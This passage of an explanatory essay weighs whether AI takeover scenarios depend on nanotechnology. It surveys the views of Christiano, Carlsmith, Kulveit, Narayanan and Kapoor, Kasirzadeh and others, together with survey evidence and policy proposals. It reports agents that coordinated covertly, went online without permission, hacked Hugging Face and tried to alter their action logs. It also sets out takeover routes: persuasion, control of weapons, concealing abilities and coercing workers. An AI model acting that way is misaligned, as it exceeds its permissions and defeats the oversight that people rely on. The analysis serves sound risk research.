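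However, people can see preparations without recognising a threat, as governments do with the robot factories in *AI 2027*. Christiano thinks an abrupt "coup" by AI systems is a real possibility. He suspects that AI could go from only doing research to controlling armed robots everywhere in less than a year. Such a coup could still come as a shock, but people would have watched the build-up to it and perhaps paid for it.

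Christiano doubts that an AI could conceal its abilities for long. Companies constantly train their systems to do impressive work, so training would select against a system that held back. Before any AI could develop nanotechnology, people would have seen other systems do slightly less impressive things. This argument is strongest against a system that hides all its talents, but an AI could do excellent work and still conceal how it intended to use its skills.

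An AI seeking a decisive advantage could use a cyberattack to shut down power grids and communications, but people could disconnect and repair the machines, and the AI needs electricity too. It could buy laboratories and influence, but a government could freeze its accounts and seize its buildings. Persuasion has a better record, since human leaders have often taken over countries by winning the loyalty of officers and officials, without any new weapon. An AI could do the same, or combine these means, but it would depend on allies who might change their minds.

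The closest substitute for a secret weapon would be control of existing weapons. If armies came to rely on AI for planning, communications and autonomous weapons, the AI would not have to overpower them from outside, though it would still face rivals, possibly including other AI systems. Christiano expects that before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, defenders would have better technology than they have in the scenario.

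**Independence** from human workers is the hardest of nanotechnology's contributions to replace. Of the slower means, only a large robot industry could provide it, and that would take years to build. But an AI might not need independence to take control. It could keep people working through pay, threats or dependence on its services, as human rulers do. It would need independence only if it were going to kill its workers or had to survive their refusal to work.

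Slower routes would therefore give more warning, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would use it well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no clear alarm. People might also draw the wrong lesson from a smaller disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

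They contrast AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA could trace the probable causes because its engineers understood the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. This is a good reason not to count on warnings, but a takeover that required years of visible preparation would still give people more chances to find the fault or stop the project than one that required none.

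Removing molecular machines from the scenario most weakens the conclusion that everyone could die suddenly, with no earlier sign of trouble. It also makes it harder to believe that one AI could win from a single data centre, with few human helpers and before people had handed anything important over to AI. A slow or contested loss of control remains possible, because AI systems could gain power through the jobs, money and weapons people gave them. A sudden coup after a long build-up also remains possible.

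### Arguments that do without it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one such argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in 2021. He writes that he focuses less than some others on very rapid gains in capability, recursive self-improvement, or one actor dominating the world. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them.
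2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

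Carlsmith first put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in a similar form, from misaligned goals to power-seeking to disempowerment. None of Carlsmith's premises specifies a weapon, so problems with assemblers bear only on the fifth. That premise still requires some way for AI to disempower people, and a reader who doubts every route should give it a low probability. But it does not require a single system to take control alone, because many systems could each take a little power.

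Christiano is an even more direct example of someone who rejects Yudkowsky's story and still fears the outcome. He thinks the story of sudden nanotechnology is very unlikely, and expects AI to improve itself gradually, through the same kind of research that people do. But he also thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". Once AI has a large impact, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and possibly within months.

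His slower takeoff gives people an advantage they lack in the one-week story. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up safety research greatly. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents on a safety problem gives this some support, but results on that problem could be scored clearly. If most safety work is harder to score than capability work, AI may speed it up less.

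Recent official and scientific reports that take loss of control seriously, such as the International AI Safety Report, do not cite nanobots.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, departs furthest from the scenario. It argues that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't, and a government that gets its revenue from AI-run industry has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because economic power buys political influence and shapes what people read and believe.

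This argument does not require an intelligence explosion or an AI that plots against its makers. It does require that AI replace people in most work, and that people lose their votes, their property rights or the will to use them before they change course. They would probably have years of warning, but each step would be profitable or convenient for whoever took it, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop. The argument is weaker as a case for extinction, because people without influence could still live, even comfortably, as long as the systems they no longer controlled provided for them.

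## Is the scenario a useful guide for planning and public debate?

### Missed dates

Anyone who plans around the scenario needs a rough idea of when its technologies might arrive, and its supporters have been wrong about that before. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, guessed that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010". Freitas and Merkle's nanofactory project, which was due to finish three of its four stages by 2023, finished none.

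Some forecasts of AI progress that sounded just as strange have done much better. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recall in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a test of hard science questions, and two years later the best models outscored people with doctoral training in those subjects. *AI 2027* forecast that its progress multiplier would rise from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027. This was not far from METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic by October 2026, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

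These successes are selected examples, and Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong. In the failed nanotechnology forecasts, people who knew the theory well badly underestimated the laboratory work. The fastest versions of the takeover story depend on the same kind of judgment, although the failed forecasts were about human engineers and so don't show how fast a superintelligence would work.

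### Mistakes that experts notice

The physicist who disputed Yudkowsky's account of the bonds in proteins thinks that such mistakes do lasting damage because they act as a "gullibility filter". Chemists who hear about "covalently bonded" alternatives to biology recognise the error and stop listening, which leaves an audience less able to check the argument and more likely to accept whatever sounds scientific.

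The nanotechnology in the scenario could plausibly lead a chemist to dismiss it, but nobody has measured this effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people think the danger comes from rogue AI, when it comes from slow harm to society. Another said the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. None of the five answers printed in the survey mentions nanotechnology, but they were selected and came from AI experts, so they provide almost no evidence about why a chemist might dismiss the scenario.

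The filter is not complete, since two scientists did check the claim and Yudkowsky withdrew part of it. The argument about self-improving AI also still has some eminent supporters. Hinton and Bengio co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues, which mentions atom-by-atom manufacturing only once, as a possible benefit of faster progress. They made their case without asking readers to accept any disputed chemistry, and others who want scientists to take loss of control seriously can do the same.

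### Does the story distract from present harm?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses such risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, and the science writer Adam Becker argue more broadly that visions of superintelligence serve the wealthy people who promote them and draw attention away from the harm that AI companies do now.

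The charge combines several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers separately. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harm. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and this investment made people worry more. Even if talk of extinction did attract money, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harm as a result.

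The suspicion of commercial motives fits the scenario's promise of self-improving AI better than its warning of extinction. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, in an article published the week Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors have reason to buy shares in a company that may soon automate its own research, but not in one whose product may kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop such companies altogether.

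The best evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

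Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. "Not significant" means that the result could easily be due to chance, after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many comparisons they made.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
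|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

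If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, the last three rows would contain negative numbers. Only one row does, and the larger third study did not reproduce that result. In every group of that study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines once. They could not measure the effects of years of news coverage, or how parliaments and research funds divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion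 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and says one should generally assume that claims of distraction are false, but one set of survey experiments can't support so broad a rule.

Experts have not settled on a single danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received votes from 12.5 percent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. "Dangerous capabilities" received 21.6 percent. The survey covers only five years, so it is weak evidence of how these experts rank more distant dangers.

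### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the scenario gives people the wrong picture of AI. They set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

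They argue that change will be slow because better AI methods must be developed into useful products, and people then need time to change how they work. Electric power hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods before it paid off. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of all working hours. Even after a sudden leap in AI methods, product development and changes in working habits would still take time.

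Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but they deny that capability must bring power, because organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a machine in charge of a factory. To guard against a system that behaves well only until it has enough power, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better methods of detecting deception and on defences outside the AI, such as secure infrastructure.

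"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the risk of an AI takeover to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it was not, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison is a good argument for more research, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to act before the results are in.

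The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can put a new model to work without persuading customers or regulators. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Nobody had trusted these agents with important decisions, so slow adoption was no protection. However, people did find out and could respond, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their essay also leaves out military AI, and with it the risk that an AI gains control of existing weapons.

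A later reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but readers' hopes or fears are not evidence against a forecast, whether it is this essay or *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor have since stated more clearly what could prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and added that he was not losing sleep over that possibility.

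Narayanan explains his reasons in a note on Anthropic's measurements of how much of its research is led by AI. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. In programming, he says, many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to notice trouble. He thinks a loop with no people in it, which would remove those chances, would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

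This brings him closer to Chan and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect human institutions to slow AI's effects on society. But the disagreement now depends less on whether it makes sense to speak of superintelligence and much more on whether companies can close the self-improvement loop, which measurements can help to settle.

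### One blow or many

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or permanent decline. The nanotechnology scenario is an extreme case of this hypothesis. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

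Her example of the second is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda and faked recordings have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war. None of these developments would end civilisation alone, and no AI in the story plans the outcome.

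Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from Covid-19, which is evidence against permanence. Her story also needs many things to go wrong together, so it has the same weakness as a takeover story with many steps. It is less useful as a forecast of extinction than as a reminder that ordinary harms can make each other worse.

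Narayanan and Kapoor also want more attention to gradual harm, and they compare this to Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they think such harm is unlikely to be existential, and they worry less about attackers than about companies and governments using AI for their own ends. They think inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press are serious harms in themselves, whether or not they could bring down civilisation.

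MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion but criticise the narrow focus on AI takeover. They reject the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on whether AI has the right aims. Their list of concerns includes new weapons, such as nanotechnology, drone swarms and engineered diseases, as well as people using AI to seize power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

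"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of speed by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Leaders could make terrible mistakes at that pace even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

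### Different premises, different policies

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, enforced by international agreement. This follows from their premises that people get only one chance and that a superintelligence could act before anyone noticed, since inspectors and emergency plans would then come too late. Their reasoning does not depend on nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would strengthen the case for stopping beforehand if it shortened the time between a dangerous model and an unbeatable one.

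Chan and colleagues accept that the loop might run very fast, but they allow that experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much. Their proposals have three parts:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, and how they divide spending between staff and computing. Outside inspectors might work inside companies, as they do at American nuclear power stations.
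- **Pacing.** Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, require companies to test some systems on networks cut off from the internet, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres.
- **Preparation.** Governments would write emergency plans, protect checks on official power and pay for better medical defences. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person.

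They also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning action now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, stronger computer security, and checks on the materials and equipment needed to make a biological weapon. They oppose "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because the knowledge is already widespread and dependence on a few models creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

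| Who | What they expect | What they ask for | Main danger if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence that people can't stop | A worldwide halt | People lose or delay large benefits and give governments great power over computing |
| Chan and colleagues | Possibly explosive AI progress, with uncertain effects on other technology | Visibility, pacing and preparation | The measures are too slow, or governments abuse them |
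| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow change, with people in control | Resilience and wide access to AI | Powerful models are already too widespread to control |

Many of the proposals are compatible. Everyone but the most confident optimists would want to know whether a company is about to close the loop, and better defences against pandemics help against terrorists as well as AI. The proposals conflict mainly over who should have powerful models. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and many separate bodies that watch for accumulating harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise can avoid the conflict, because central control might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the concentration of power that they fear. They admit that openly released models would have the opposite drawback, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

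### How to estimate the missing half

Some of this disagreement persists because hardly anyone has worked out how long particular technologies would take. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's claim that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or something equally remarkable within a year or two. Researchers have studied how good such agents might become, but rarely how hard the technology would be for them. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a procedure with three steps:

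1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need, or what resources.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of a solar power industry built by plentiful robots. The study found that the industry could double in size within weeks.

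There are precedents for working out a technology long before anyone can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got there. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, his equation is

v = u ln(m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub>)

where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are its mass before and after burning the fuel. Orbit requires about 8 kilometres a second. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach about 4.4 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh about six times as much at the start as at the end. With an exhaust of 1 kilometre a second, which is generous for gunpowder, it must weigh 3,000 times as much. The calculation ruled out one fuel and showed that another could work, but it could not tell him when somebody would build the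 engine. Arthur C. Clarke was similarly about 19 years early with his plan to relay radio and television around the world through three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator.

Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to make its point and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. It also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a study found that a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could build an assembler within a few years, then more intelligent systems could too. If the study found that they probably couldn't, people could argue about which further abilities would make the difference.

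A study of assemblers would first have to say whether it means a sealed factory with outside supplies or a machine that lives in the open air and feeds itself. It would then have to estimate:

- how many different reactions the builder needs, and how often calculations predict them correctly;
- how often a step fails in a way that the builder can't notice or repair;
- whether the parts work at the intended temperature without too much friction or heat;
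- how many generations of tools lie between a laboratory microscope and a machine that can make all its own parts;
- how long each generation takes to build and test, and how much of that work can run side by side.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last two matter so much. Suppose human researchers would need 40 years, with 30 for thinking and planning and 10 for experiments that must be done in sequence. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in 11 days but would still need about ten years for the experiments. If better planning also halved the number of experiments, and automated laboratories ran each one five times as fast, the total would fall to about a year. The study would need a separate estimate for an AI that had to work in secret, without such laboratories.
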